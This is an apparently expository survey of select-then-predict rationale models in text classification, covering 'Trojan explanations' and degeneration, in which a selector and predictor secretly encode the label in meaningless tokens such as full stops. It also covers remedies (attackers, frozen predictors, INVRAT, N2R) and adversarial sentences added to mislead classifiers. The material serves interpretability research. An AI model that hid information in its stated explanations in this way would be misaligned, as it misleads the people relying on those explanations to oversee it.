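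In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a reviewer who finds a film about the history of Iran interesting and is only disappointed that it is so short. Suppose "Iran" predicts a negative label more reliably than "disappointed" does, since people also write "not disappointed". Suppose too that the selector learned from human highlights, which avoid "Iran" because it would be an objectionable reason. The selector can then pick "disappointed" only in texts that also mention Iran. This makes "disappointed" an excellent sign of the negative class, and the predictor learns to rely on it. Replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would turn the prediction positive, yet someone reading the rationale would think the model had merely given too much weight to one harmless word. They call this a dominant selector, because it has in effect made the decision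 before the predictor receives its input.

*The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (Zheng, Booth and colleagues, 2021) compares a rationale to the list of numbers that an image classifier computes just before its final step, because the selector's choice of words remains unexplained. Those numbers also condense the input, and similar images get similar numbers, but people rarely accept them as an explanation because the network that produced them is opaque. The comparison is a little harsh, since a reader can check whether selected words support the predicted class but can't do so with a list of numbers. It does hold for how the words are selected, because the selector is just as opaque as the image classifier.

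### How a mask can carry the label

Zheng and colleagues describe a model whose rationales are useless as explanations. An ordinary classifier first reads the whole review. A selector then keeps the first word of the review (such as "The") if the classifier predicts a positive label, and the first two words ("The film") if it predicts a negative one. A predictor trained on these rationales only has to count words. The full model still satisfies the exclusion guarantee and can be as accurate as the classifier inside it.

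A second version is much harder to spot, because most readers would accept its rationales. The selector keeps the three most positive words in the text after a positive verdict and the three most negative after a negative one. Another network then learns to imitate the classifier and the selector together, which gives the final model the standard two-part design. In a mixed review, the three words fit whichever verdict the hidden classifier reached, but they don't show how it reached that verdict.

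Jacovi and Goldberg call a rationale a "Trojan explanation" if it carries information in a form its readers don't expect. The mask itself may encode the label, for example by whether the highlights fall near the beginning or the end. The label may also be encoded in an arbitrary property of the selected words, such as commas for one class and full stops for the other. Or the selector may leave out evidence for every class but one, and the predictor defaults to the remaining class. This last case can be legitimate, since the absence of complaints is a fair reason to call a review positive, but a highlight cannot show that absence.

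Selecting a single word can be enough to encode the label, since a 145-word review offers 145 choices and a positive-or-negative label needs only two. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) proves that, under three assumptions, the best solution selects at most one feature per input, and its position encodes the class for the predictor. The assumptions are that the full input determines the label, that there are no more classes than input features, and that the training loss rises with each selected feature. If the label is uncertain, different masks can encode different probabilities. The length penalty worsens the problem because it rewards the shortest code.

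The proof concerns the best possible solution, which training may not reach, but Jethani and colleagues also found a clear case in practice. On 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, L2X, which trains a selector and a predictor together, classified 96.0% of the images correctly from a single selected pixel per image. A network given all the pixels classified 97.8% correctly.

To find out how much those pixels showed about the digit, Jethani and colleagues trained a separate evaluator, EVAL-X, on images in which a coin flip decided whether to keep each pixel. The coin flips had nothing to do with the digit, so the evaluator could learn what the visible pixels showed but not the code. Given the pixels that L2X had selected, EVAL-X identified the digit correctly 11.4% of the time, about as often as random guessing among ten digits. Training a new evaluator on L2X's own selections, as some researchers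 recommend, would have missed the problem because that evaluator could have learned the code too.

Even a selector that passes on real evidence can leave out something essential. Jethani and colleagues give the example of patients with chest pain. A blood test for troponin, a sign of heart injury, may determine whether heart imaging or a chest X-ray better predicts the risk of death. A selector can use the troponin value to choose the scan, then pass on only the scan. The predictor can infer which rule to apply from the type of scan, so the model loses no accuracy when the rationale omits the troponin value. In three synthetic datasets, one feature determined in every case which other features were relevant, but L2X selected it in only 24%, 31% and 62% of cases.

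### How the code arises during training

The selected words can become a code for the label without anyone intending it, because the training loss of Lei and colleagues does not require the words to matter for the reason a reader would assume.

Take 100 positive and 100 negative reviews that all contain full stops. In this collection, a full stop says nothing about the label, since half of the reviews that contain one are positive. Now suppose that at some point in training the selector picks the full stop in 90 of the positive reviews and 10 of the negative ones. The predictor receives 100 rationales with a full stop, and 90 of them come from positive reviews:

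$$P(\text{positive} \mid \text{full stop selected}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.5}{0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.5} = 0.9$$

Of the 100 rationales without a full stop, 90 come from negative reviews. The predictor lowers its error by learning both regularities. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, so selecting the full stop in a positive review now gives a loss of $-\ln 0.9 = 0.11$, and leaving it out gives $-\ln 0.1 = 2.30$. Training therefore pushes the selector to pick the full stop in the remaining ten positive reviews. The losses are reversed for negative reviews, so the selector also learns to drop the full stop in the remaining ten of those. The predictor then becomes more confident, which widens the difference in loss. A small accidental imbalance early in training can be enough to start this process. Researchers call the result degeneration,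 meaning that the selector and the predictor use meaningless words as a code for the label.

Liu and colleagues trace the problem to a shortcut in the mutual information criterion, the goal of selecting the words that are most informative about the label. Researchers measure this on pairs of rationales and labels that have been filtered by one particular selector, but treat the pairs as if they came straight from the data. Filtering can make two things dependent even if they are independent in the data. In the example, the full stop carries no information about the label in the original reviews, but after selection it carries 0.53 of the 1 bit needed to determine the label.

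The code can also arise without existing correlations in the data. In the de-correlated beer reviews, Liu and colleagues found a positive review of a "murky, semi-opaque honey" beer for which the 2016 model selected only a full stop and predicted the rating correctly. They describe the example as cherry-picked, so it shows that degeneration happens but not how often.

### Traces of a code in trained models

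Jacovi and Goldberg looked for codes by training another network on the masks alone, given as strings of ones and zeros. If the masks carry no information about the models' decisions, this network should do no better than guessing. They tested the 2016 model, HardKuma and FRESH, a method that trains the selector first and then the predictor. A dash means they could not get the training to converge.

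| Accuracy from the mask alone (%) | Guessing | 2016 model | HardKuma | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film-review sentences) | 50.0 | 59.7 | 62.8 | 52.2 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 50.0 | 69.1 | – | 54.2 |
| Elec (product reviews) | 50.0 | 60.8 | – | 58.4 |
| AG News (news topics) | 25.0 | 41.4 | 42.4 | 35.4 |
| Evidence Inference (clinical trials) | 33.3 | 33.5 | – | 38.9 |
| 20 Newsgroups (forum topics) | 5.0 | – | 9.5 | 11.1 |

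Most of the masks carry information, but this could happen without the selector and predictor developing a code, for instance if reviewers tend to put complaints near the end. FRESH beats guessing on every dataset even though its selector and predictor never adapt to each other during training, which suggests that such patterns in the text explain part of the effect. Jacovi and Goldberg also tried to predict the decisions from a rationale's length and how many capital letters and punctuation marks it contains. On IMDB, these counts gave 57.8% accuracy for the 2016 model's rationales and 51.2% for the full texts, so the selection had strengthened a signal that no reader would look for. Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that neither test proves that the predictor uses the signal.

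*Investigating Unfaithful Behavior in Neural Rationale Models* (Holvoet, 2025), a Delft master's thesis, reports a more decisive test on FEVER, a dataset in which each text consists of a claim and a document that supports or refutes it. Judging a claim requires reading it, and a classifier trained on the documents alone got only 56% of the test cases right. Holvoet then trained select-then-predict models with an extra penalty for selecting any word of the claim. The best models selected 0% of the claim and still reached 80% on the test data when they kept 10% of the text, and 78% when they kept 20%. The selector must have passed information about the claim to the predictor through its choice of words from the document.

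Holvoet also gave these rationales to an independent predictor $f^*$ that had learned from full texts, and measured the difference in accuracy:

$$u = \text{acc}\big(f(z \odot x)\big) - \text{acc}\big(f^*(z \odot x)\big)$$

On the validation data, the model's own predictor reached 82% and the independent one 49%, so $u$ was 0.33. One rationale for a claim about Papua consisted mainly of the words "papua", "guinea" and "indonesia", with "papua" repeated many times, and the model used it to classify the claim as supported. Holvoet read the rationales and computed attribution scores to look for the code, but did not find it.

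The penalty forced these models to use a code, but some models developed one without it. In seven ordinary training runs for each rationale length, the selected share of the claim ranged from 2% to 94%, depending only on the random starting point. Some runs that selected 2% to 4% of the claim reached 75% to 77% test accuracy. The results were weaker on MultiRC, where models that selected nothing from the question and answer scored 60% and 64%, compared with 74% for a classifier given the full text.

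Liu and colleagues also tested what a predictor can learn from meaningless rationales. They trained a selector to pick 10% of each beer review without regard to the label, and then trained a predictor on these fragments. Its training accuracy for the aroma rating reached about 95%, close to that of a predictor trained on the full text. When they gave the same fragments to the full-text predictor, its accuracy was only about 58%, so the fragments contained little sentiment.

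This experiment shows that high training accuracy is not evidence of a good rationale. It is weaker evidence that the selector and predictor share a code, because this selector was not rewarded for transmitting anything. The predictor also did badly on validation data, which suggests that it had memorised quirks of the training texts. The 58% may understate how much information the fragments contained, since the full-text predictor had never trained on fragments.

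A reader who understood how the selector chooses words could tell whether they explain the label or are just a code for it. To test whether people have that understanding, Zheng and colleagues replaced single words in film-review sentences with near-synonyms and considered only replacements that left the prediction unchanged. In a separate check of 100 replacements, people judged that 91 kept the same sentiment, and that the same rationale was still adequate for all 91. Yet the rationale changed after 33.5% of the replacements for HardKuma and 22.6% for the 2016 model. With HardKuma, only 29.6% of the changes occurred at the replaced word, and changes were often five or more words away from it. Graduate students with a background in machine learning saw ten of the models' decisions and then matched rationales to the original and altered sentences. They got 45 of 80 right, which is consistent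 with guessing. These results make it hard to claim that people can rule out a code by looking at examples, although an unstable selector isn't necessarily using one.

### Searching for the code with an attacker

Liu and colleagues developed a method that looks for codes during training and discourages them. They add a second selector, the attacker, which learns to pick words that make the predictor choose the wrong class. For two classes, with $a$ for the attacker and $H_c$ for the usual prediction loss, the attacker minimises

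$$H_c\big(1 - y,\; f(a(x) \odot x)\big)$$

If the predictor treats a selected full stop as a sign of a positive review, the attacker can make it classify a negative review as positive by selecting a full stop from that review. The attack should usually fail if the predictor relies on actual praise, because most negative reviews contain little praise to select.

Training alternates between the attacker and the original model. When the model's turn comes, the predictor still learns to classify the ordinary rationales, but its loss also includes the term

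$$H_c\big([0.5,\, 0.5],\; f(a(x) \odot x)\big)$$

This term is lowest when the predictor gives both classes a probability of 0.5 for the attacker's words. So the predictor has to treat the full stop as uninformative, and the selector gains less from picking it.

Some negative reviews do contain praise, and the attacker can find it. Liu and colleagues therefore calculated whether the extra term would make the predictor ignore praise altogether. Suppose the selector picks a phrase in a share $P_1$ of positive reviews and never in negative ones, and the attacker picks it in a share $P_2$ of negative reviews. The predictor's probability of "positive" for this phrase then settles at

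$$1 - \frac{P_2}{2(P_1 + P_2)}$$

Real praise might have $P_1 = 1$ and $P_2 = 0.2$, which gives 0.92. A full stop, which the attacker can find in every negative review, has $P_2 = 1$ and gives 0.75. By this calculation, the extra term makes real praise the better choice for the selector, though the code still has some value.

The extra term worked better in the experiments than the calculation would suggest. Without it, the attacks succeeded at a very high rate on all three beer datasets, which is the study's best evidence that ordinary predictors rely on interchangeable, trivial details. With it, the success rate fell to around 50%, about what random classification would give.

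The selected words also matched human highlights better. The table gives F1 scores (out of 100) for models that select about 10% of the text. FR, an earlier remedy for degeneration, uses a shared network for the selector and the predictor. The BERT columns repeat the FR comparison with a pretrained transformer instead of the small recurrent network.

| Dataset | 2016 model | With attacker | FR | With attacker | FR, BERT | With attacker, BERT |
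|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer: appearance | 48.8 | 57.8 | 50.8 | 57.7 | 26.4 | 33.6 |
| Beer: aroma | 63.7 | 66.6 | 64.2 | 66.9 | 34.8 | 40.5 |
| Beer: palate | 58.7 | 62.0 | 60.2 | 62.6 | 30.9 | 33.3 |
| Hotel: location | 47.1 | 51.7 | 57.1 | 57.3 | – | – |
| Hotel: service | 33.5 | 47.1 | 44.8 | 47.7 | – | – |
| Hotel: cleanliness | 31.6 | 36.4 | 38.7 | 39.4 | – | – |

The attacker improved the score in every comparison, including those with 20% and 30% of the beer review text selected. For beer appearance, the model with the attacker selected slightly more text (10.8% against 10.1%). People highlighted 18.5% of the words on average, so this difference raises the highest possible F1 from about 71 to about 74, which is too little to account for the nine-point gain. The largest gain, on hotel service, is less certain because Liu and colleagues took the 2016 model's score from the earlier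 FR paper.

All the text results come from a single random seed. Liu and colleagues consider this sufficient because the improvement appears across many datasets and lengths. The direction of the effect is consistent, but its size could easily depend on the seed, because the rationales of similar models varied so much in Guerreiro and Martins's five-run comparison. Liu and colleagues used five seeds for tasks on graphs, where the model selects nodes instead of words. On one of these datasets, the attacker raised F1 from 36.4 to 40.0, with standard deviations of 3.8 and 2.5. Several of the gains on text are no larger than this 3.6-point gain.

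With BERT, the best F1 score for appearance drops from 57.8 to 33.6, which is a further reason for caution. A stronger network might make it easier for the selector to predict the label by itself, so Holvoet suggests trying weaker selectors. But Liu and colleagues also removed the penalty for scattered words in the BERT runs to match an earlier study, so the network is not the only difference. F1 also measures only plausibility, so the disguised model of Zheng and colleagues could score well even if its selected words just signal the label.

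### Other ways of blocking the code

The earliest of these remedies penalizes the selector for leaving out real evidence. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019) adds a third player, a complement predictor that tries to classify the text from the unselected words. Training rewards the selector when the ordinary predictor does well and the complement predictor does badly. A rationale that consists of a full stop scores poorly, because the complement predictor can use all the praise in the rest of the review. In one version, the selector first predicts the label from the full text and then uses this prediction to choose words, which at least makes the early decision an explicit part of the model.

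The third player pushes informative words into the rationale, but it can't remove a code from it. Zheng and colleagues point out that the selector can include all the real evidence and still keep the cue of one or two opening words. The predictor may then use only the cue, while the additional words make the rationale look more convincing. The remedy would help more in the "Iran" example. A complement predictor could use "Iran" if the selector left it out, so training would tend to draw the word into the rationale, where people could see it.

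A2R, from *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021), adds a second predictor that receives the full text, with each word weighted by attention instead of being kept or dropped. Training penalises disagreement between the two predictors, which discourages the first from relying on full stops, because the second also receives the rest of the review. The second predictor also addresses interlocking, in which a predictor adapts to a poor selection and its feedback then keeps the selector from finding a better one. The A2R paper notes the criticism that an opaque selector may not find the true causes of the label, and claims only to alleviate this problem.

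In *Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment for Self-explaining Rationalization*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) object that two predictors can give the same output while relying on different words. The additional predictors in A2R and the three-player model also train from scratch alongside the selector, so an early bias in the selection can affect them too.

FR is simpler: its selector and predictor share one encoder, the part of a network that turns words into vectors. Because the encoder must also process full texts for the selector, it is less free to specialise in the trivial fragments that reach the predictor. Sharing an encoder discourages a code but does not always prevent one, since adding the attacker to FR still raised its F1 for beer appearance from 50.8 to 57.7.

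Another approach checks the rationale with a predictor that can't adapt to the selector. Liu, Wang and colleagues' method, DAR, trains a predictor on full texts and then freezes it. The selected words must lead to the right label in both this frozen predictor and the model's own. A lone dash or full stop fails the check because it has no special meaning to a network trained on complete reviews. In support of this idea, they trained five versions of the 2016 model with different settings on hotel reviews. The better the predictor classified full texts, the more its rationales resembled human highlights. They report that DAR improved F1 by up to 8.6% over earlier methods.

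Holvoet's remedy is similar. It penalises differences between the outputs of the model's own predictor and a frozen full-text predictor on the same rationale. With 10% of the text selected, the average value of $u$ on FEVER fell from 0.21 to 0.08, and with 20% it fell from 0.11 to 0.03. Codes became rarer, but some gap between the predictors remained. The selected share of the claim also varied less between runs, ranging from 60% to 98%.

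Both methods depend on how a full-text predictor handles fragments, which it never saw in training. Jethani and colleagues' REAL-X avoids this by training the predictor on random subsets of the input, independently of the selector's choices. The selector then has to find a small subset that works for this predictor. On the handwritten digits, REAL-X classified 93.8% correctly, and EVAL-X classified 86.7% correctly from the selected pixels. This comparison favours REAL-X somewhat, because its predictor is trained in the same way as EVAL-X. Independent support comes from two radiologists, who ranked the selections of four methods on 50 chest X-rays and gave REAL-X an average rank of 1.08. In the synthetic data, REAL-X always selected the directing feature, but it also selected more irrelevant features than some of the other methods.

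None of these remedies guarantees that the selector chose the words for the reason they suggest. Each influences the selector during training and tests the selected words on another network, but the selector is still an opaque network that reads the whole text. For example, a fixed predictor would predict a negative label from "disappointed" even if the selector picked the word only because the text mentioned Iran.

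Jacovi and Goldberg therefore propose giving up the claim that selection comes first. They list six things that readers might reasonably take a highlight to mean, such as that the words support the decision, that they suffice for it, or that the model selected them before deciding. When the selector and the predictor both learn from the labels, the design guarantees none of the six. In their alternative, predict-select-verify, a predictor first makes a decision from the full text. A selector then looks for words that lead the same predictor to the same decision, and the program verifies that they do. The predictor also trains on randomly highlighted texts, so that it has seen fragments before.

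In this design, the selector can't determine the decision through its choice of words, because the predictor has already made the decision. Accuracy doesn't suffer, because the predictor still sees the full text. The selected words are verified to support the decision, but the design gives up the exclusion guarantee, so the predictor may have relied on other words.

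## Why the most predictive words can be the wrong or incomplete ones

Selected words can be a poor explanation even if the selector and predictor never use them as a code for the label. Most select-then-predict models learn to select the words that best predict the label, and these words may only co-occur with the real reason for it. Even when they are part of the real reason, they may not be all of it, and they usually leave out any evidence for a different label.

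### What the mutual information criterion measures

The mutual information criterion compares the uncertainty about the label before and after seeing the rationale. With $Y$ for the label and $Z$ for the selected words, the goal is

$$\max_Z I(Y; Z) = \max_Z \left[H(Y) - H(Y \mid Z)\right]$$

The entropy $H(Y)$ measures the uncertainty about the label in bits, and it is 1 bit if half of the reviews are positive. $H(Y \mid Z)$ is the average uncertainty that remains after seeing the selected words. The selector can't change $H(Y)$, so the best rationale has the lowest $H(Y \mid Z)$.

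Computing $H(Y \mid Z)$ would require the true probability $P$ of each label for every possible selection. The predictor only provides estimates, $\hat{P}$. Its usual training loss is the cross-entropy $H_c$, the average of $-\log \hat{P}(Y \mid Z)$. Adding and subtracting $\log P(Y \mid Z)$ splits this loss into two parts:

$$H_c = \underbrace{-\mathbb{E}\left[\log P(Y \mid Z)\right]}_{H(Y \mid Z)} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{P(Y \mid Z)}{\hat{P}(Y \mid Z)}\right]}_{\ge 0}$$

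The second part is zero only when the predictor's probabilities are correct. The lowest possible cross-entropy is therefore $H(Y \mid Z)$, as Liu, Deng and colleagues (2025) explain in *Breaking Free from MMI*. A selector that minimises the cross-entropy thus approximately maximises the mutual information.

Suppose reviews with a certain phrase are positive 90% of the time, and reviews without it are negative 90% of the time. $H(Y \mid Z)$ is then 0.47 bits. A predictor that estimates both probabilities correctly has a cross-entropy of 0.47 bits, but one that estimates them at 80% has a cross-entropy of 0.52 bits. Cross-entropy is the least accurate approximation of $H(Y \mid Z)$ early in training, when a selection may score badly only because the predictor has not yet learned to use it.

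### When other words predict the label equally well

*Invariant Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) discusses a beer review with a positive smell rating. The reviewer notes "tons of earthy aromas", says that the palate is "similar to the aroma", and sums up the beer as "very funky and earthy". All three remarks predict a good smell rating, but only the first describes the smell.

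In their toy version of this example, praise for the smell, praise in the summary and praise for the palate each agree with the smell rating 90% of the time. Each provides 0.53 bits of information about the rating, so the criterion gives no reason to prefer the remark about smell. Yet only the smell comment influences the rating. The summary is influenced by the rating, and the palate comment has no direct link to it but tends to agree with the other two remarks.

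This difference becomes visible in a second group of reviews, where 60% praise the smell instead of 50%. Praise for the smell still goes with a positive rating 90% of the time. But 58% of the ratings are now positive, which changes what a favourable summary indicates:

$$P(\text{positive} \mid \text{favourable summary}) = \frac{0.58 \times 0.9}{0.58 \times 0.9 + 0.42 \times 0.1} \approx 0.926$$

The probability of a negative rating after an unfavourable summary drops to 0.867. For the palate comment, the two probabilities are 0.912 and 0.883. Only the smell comment predicts the rating equally well in both groups.

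Chang and colleagues call such groups environments and suggest beer brands as one possible choice. Their method, INVRAT, looks for informative words that also satisfy

$$H(Y \mid Z, E) = H(Y \mid Z)$$

where $E$ is the environment. In other words, once the predictor has the rationale, knowing the environment should not help. INVRAT tests this with two predictors that receive the same rationale. One also receives the environment, and the other does not. With $L_e$ and $L_i$ for their losses, the selector minimises

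$$L_i + \lambda\, h(L_i - L_e)$$

where $h$ is an increasing function, such as the difference itself. If knowing the environment lowers the loss, the selector pays a penalty for its choice of words. In the toy example, this difference is less than 0.002 bits if the two groups are equally large, so real environments need to differ much more than these do.

Chang and colleagues also prove that, in a model with these three kinds of remark, the smell comment gives the lowest loss in the worst possible test environment. The proof assumes that the relation between the smell comment and the rating never changes. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), which studies the general technique behind INVRAT, makes the same assumption. It also assumes that the false correlations vary between the training environments, because the technique would not reject a shortcut that works equally well in all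 of them.

In their first experiment, Chang and colleagues added a comma or a full stop to the beginning of film reviews. The mark agreed with the label in 90% of the reviews in one training environment and 70% in the other, but in only 10% and 30% in the two halves of the test data. The 2016 model selected the mark in 78.24% of the test reviews and had an accuracy of 72.25%. INVRAT never selected it and had an accuracy of 87.05%. Chang and colleagues left out the three-player model because it would have to select the mark to keep it from the complement predictor, so that remedy for degeneration would make this problem worse.

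The second experiment used beer reviews with strongly correlated ratings, which earlier studies had avoided. The table gives F1 scores against human highlights for rationales of 20 words.

| Method | Appearance | Aroma | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 model | 12.3 | 34.3 | 21.6 |
| Three-player model | 14.5 | 35.8 | 22.6 |
| INVRAT | 53.5 | 42.6 | 48.0 |

INVRAT also had the highest F1 with 10 and 30 words, except for aroma with 10 words, where the three-player model was 0.2 points ahead. Comparing the models' accuracy would not have shown this difference. For appearance with 20 words, the three-player model classified 82.6% of the validation reviews correctly and INVRAT 81.3%, although their rationales had little in common.

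The choice of environments favoured INVRAT. Chang and colleagues already knew which correlation they wanted to remove, so they grouped the reviews by how well the other aspects' ratings predicted the target rating. Someone who doesn't know what shortcut to expect would find it much harder to choose the groups.

### Adjusting for the context of a text

Yue, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Interventional Rationalization*, also argue that environments are hard to observe, and replace them with a calculation from causal inference. Their example is a program that predicts the criminal charge from a description of the case. During a trivial quarrel, a defendant punched a man, who fell and hit his head. The defendant tried to resuscitate him at once, but the man died in hospital. The correct charge is manslaughter, but intentional homicide is more common and words about violence and death often accompany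 it, so a classifier may predict that charge and ignore the words that indicate negligence.

In their analysis, a context $c$ affects both the words in the text and the words that the selector picks. Such a common cause is called a confounder. Their method, Inter_RAT, uses the possible labels as a partial record of it. An ordinary selector in effect weights each context by its probability given the text. The adjusted one weights it by its overall probability:

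$$P(Z \mid X) = \sum_c P(Z \mid X, c)\, P(c \mid X), \qquad P(Z \mid do(X)) = \sum_c P(Z \mid X, c)\, P(c)$$

Writing $do(X)$ means treating the text as if someone had set it from outside, which cuts its link to the context. Suppose the selector picks the words about negligence with probability 0.2 when the context is homicide and 0.8 when it is manslaughter. Homicide accounts for only 60% of all cases, but the violent description makes it 90% likely. Without the adjustment, the probability of selecting these words is $0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 0.8 = 0.26$. With the adjustment, it is $0.6 \times 0.2 + 0.4 \times 0.8 = 0.44$.

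The adjustment can only correct for recorded causes. For example, if a good brewery makes beers that both smell and taste good, the smell labels alone don't identify the brewery. Yue and colleagues also argue that the limit on rationale length creates false correlations between the rationale and the label, and make a second adjustment for these.

They report that experiments on three datasets support the method, but a later comparison does not. Liu, Deng and colleagues ran Inter_RAT on two beer and two hotel datasets, and its F1 was lower than the 2016 model's on all four, for example 51.4 against 66.5 on beer appearance. They found its training very unstable. However, they were testing a rival method, and they kept most of the settings from Inter_RAT's original beer experiments, which may have put it at a disadvantage on the hotel reviews.

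### Whether rationales protect a classifier from added text

If a selector ignores irrelevant words, a misleading sentence should not affect the prediction. *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2022) tested this by adding a sentence such as "The tea looks horrible" to a favourable beer review. It compared two selectors, SPECTRA and the information-bottleneck model of Paranjape and colleagues, with an ordinary classifier that reads the full text. All three were based on BERT. Random words and sentences from Wikipedia lowered the scores by only one or two points, but sentences written to mislead lowered them more. The table gives accuracy before and after the attack, averaged over sentences added at the beginning and at the end. For SQuAD, where the task is to find the answer to a question in a passage, it gives F1.

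| Dataset | Full text | Bottleneck | SPECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 90.7 → 77.9 | 87.8 → 82.6 | 84.0 → 76.5 |
| MultiRC | 70.7 → 63.0 | 65.4 → 63.6 | 63.8 → 63.3 |
| SQuAD | 87.2 → 59.1 | 77.1 → 56.5 | 65.5 → 45.5 |
| Beer | 93.8 → 59.5 | 93.8 → 88.0 | 95.4 → 89.7 |
| Hotel | 99.5 → 79.3 | 94.0 → 59.3 | 94.5 → 51.3 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that rationale models are generally more robust on four of the five tasks, because their scores drop less under attack. But a smaller drop doesn't always mean a higher score after the attack. On SQuAD, the full-text model still scored highest, and on MultiRC the three models scored within a point of each other. The beer reviews were the only task where both rationale models had a large advantage.

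The hotel models, which judged cleanliness, failed because their selectors chose the misleading words. The bottleneck selector chose the adjective in "My car is dirty" or "My car is clean" 98.5% of the time, while the beer selector chose "horrible" or "fabulous" in the sentence about tea only 20.5% of the time. The position of the misleading sentence also mattered. On SQuAD, adding one at the end lowered the bottleneck model's score from 77.1 to 72.1, while adding one at the beginning lowered it to 40.9.

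Training on human highlights made the drops larger. On MultiRC, it raised the match with human highlights from 15.8 to 36.1, but it also raised the share of cases in which the selector included the misleading sentence from 35.8% to 58.7%. The selector had apparently learned to recognise relevant sentences without learning to reject false ones. Adding two random Wikipedia sentences to each training text and penalising the selector for choosing them did help. This raised the bottleneck model's accuracy under attack on FEVER from 82.6% to 87.0%.

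A model's rationale can change even when its prediction doesn't. *Adversarial Attack for Explanation Robustness of Rationalization Models* (2024) added short triggers to the input text, which changed the words the models selected but not their predictions. Training the models to withstand attacks on their predictions did not make their rationales significantly more stable.

### Why a second compliment adds so little

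A selector can also find one real reason for a label and miss others. Liu, Deng and colleagues give the example of a restaurant review that says the food is very delicious and then adds "I like it very much". Either phrase is enough to predict a positive label, so once the selector has found one, adding the other hardly improves the prediction.

With $R_1$ and $R_2$ for the two phrases, the second contributes

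$$I(Y; R_2 \mid R_1) = I(Y; R_1, R_2) - I(Y; R_1)$$

Suppose each phrase agrees with the label 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. The first phrase provides 0.53 bits of information about the label, and the second adds only 0.21. The second phrase doesn't improve accuracy, because the prediction stays the same when the phrases agree, and the predictor has to guess when they disagree. The gain is even smaller if the predictor is already confident after the first phrase. If each phrase adds 3 to the score that the logistic function turns into a probability, the first reduces the loss from 0.69 to 0.05, and the second reduces it by less than 0.05. The selector therefore receives only a weak signal to include the second phrase, and a length penalty can easily outweigh it.

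Liu, Deng and colleagues looked for this effect in a trained 2016 model by replacing some of the human-highlighted words with random words from the same review. On the beer aroma data, accuracy rose and the loss fell quickly as the share of highlighted words in the rationale increased to about 60%, and both improved more slowly after that.

Mutual information does not always show diminishing returns, as Liu, Deng and colleagues acknowledge. For example, "not" and "bad" together can provide more information about a label than the sum of what each provides alone. Diminishing returns are also a defect only if readers expect a rationale to include all the evidence, since a single compliment can be sufficient without being comprehensive.

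### Selecting words by the strength of the encoder's response

Liu, Deng and colleagues propose a different goal for the selector. They measure the length, or norm, of the vector that the predictor's encoder produces from the selected words, and train the selector to minimise

$$-\log \lVert \text{Enc}(Z) \rVert_2$$

The predictor still learns to classify from the rationale, and the two take turns. The method is called N2R, short for "norm to rationale".

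The reasoning comes from research on detecting unfamiliar inputs. The weight matrices of trained networks usually respond to only some directions in their input. For example, a layer that turns $(a, b)$ into $(2a, 0)$ doubles the length of $(1, 0)$ and reduces $(0, 1)$ to zero. If training aligns the matrix with useful features, useful words should produce long vectors, and words the network has not learned to use should produce short ones. The argument is clearest for a single matrix, and a real encoder combines many with nonlinear steps, but measurements on the 2016 model support it. As the share of human-highlighted words increased, the norm (the vector's length) kept growing, and it grew faster near the end, where the loss had almost stopped improving.

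The table gives average F1 scores over five runs, with about 15% of the text selected. The last column is for a selector that minimises both the prediction loss and the new norm loss.

| Dataset | 2016 model | N2R | Both losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer: appearance | 66.5 | 72.7 | 75.2 |
| Beer: aroma | 65.8 | 68.7 | 71.3 |
| Hotel: service | 46.8 | 48.6 | 49.5 |
| Hotel: cleanliness | 35.6 | 39.8 | 40.4 |

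N2R also scored higher than the other select-then-predict methods in the comparison, but some of the gains are uncertain. On beer aroma, it scored 2.9 points higher than the 2016 model, whose scores had a standard deviation of 10.4 between runs. For hotel service, Liu, Deng and colleagues calculate a 5.1% improvement over the next-best method using the combined method's score of 49.5. With N2R's own score of 48.6, the improvement is 3.2%. A fine-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored 53.3 on this dataset.

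The combined method did best on all four datasets, so the results support adding the norm to mutual information more than replacing mutual information with it. The evaluation also relies on human highlights, whereas the argument is about what the network uses. The norm doesn't depend on the vector's direction. A shortcut the predictor has learned may produce a long vector, and so may a complaint in a positive review.

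### Finding the evidence for each class

Product reviews often list both advantages and disadvantages, but a single rationale either mixes them or omits one side. In *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) trained selectors to find evidence for any class the user asks about.

For the positive class, one selector picks words from positive reviews and another picks words from negative reviews. A discriminator network receives only the selected words and estimates whether they came from a positive review. Both selectors learn to pick words that the discriminator will attribute to a positive review. A similar setup with the classes swapped produces the evidence for the negative class.

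Suppose "delicious" appears in 40% of positive reviews and 5% of negative ones. The selectors can only pick words that are in the review, so the first can pick "delicious" in 40% of its reviews and the second in only 5%. With equal numbers of both kinds of review, the discriminator will then give "delicious" a probability of $0.40 / (0.40 + 0.05) = 0.89$ of coming from a positive review. Picking a full stop that appears in every review doesn't help the first selector, because the second can pick it just as often. Chang and colleagues conclude that their method does not suffer from degeneration, but their proof assumes that words occur independently within each class and that the selectors choose each one independently.

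Mutual information is a sum with one term for each class:

$$I(Y; Z) = \sum_y P(y)\; \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{P(Z \mid y)}{P(Z)} \;\middle|\; Y = y\right]$$

Under the same assumptions, each game maximises a generalised version of one term, using only words that are more common in that class. The table gives F1 scores for the evidence for the actual label. The post hoc method trains two selectors, each of which learns to raise the score of one class in a fixed full-text classifier.

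| Dataset | 2016 model | Post hoc selectors | Class-wise game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon: books | 29.5 | 39.8 | 43.6 |
| Amazon: electronics | 31.3 | 38.8 | 46.4 |
| Beer: appearance | 56.2 | 50.4 | 59.9 |
| Beer: aroma | 57.3 | 39.8 | 40.1 |
| Beer: palate | 47.5 | 29.4 | 50.9 |

The class-wise game did poorly on aroma, possibly because the human highlights there often mix praise and criticism, whereas each of the game's rationales is supposed to contain only one. On both Amazon datasets, its evidence for the opposite label was more precise than the post hoc selectors' (72.2% against 70.2% for books, and 76.4% against 72.6% for electronics), but its F1 was lower because it selected less text.

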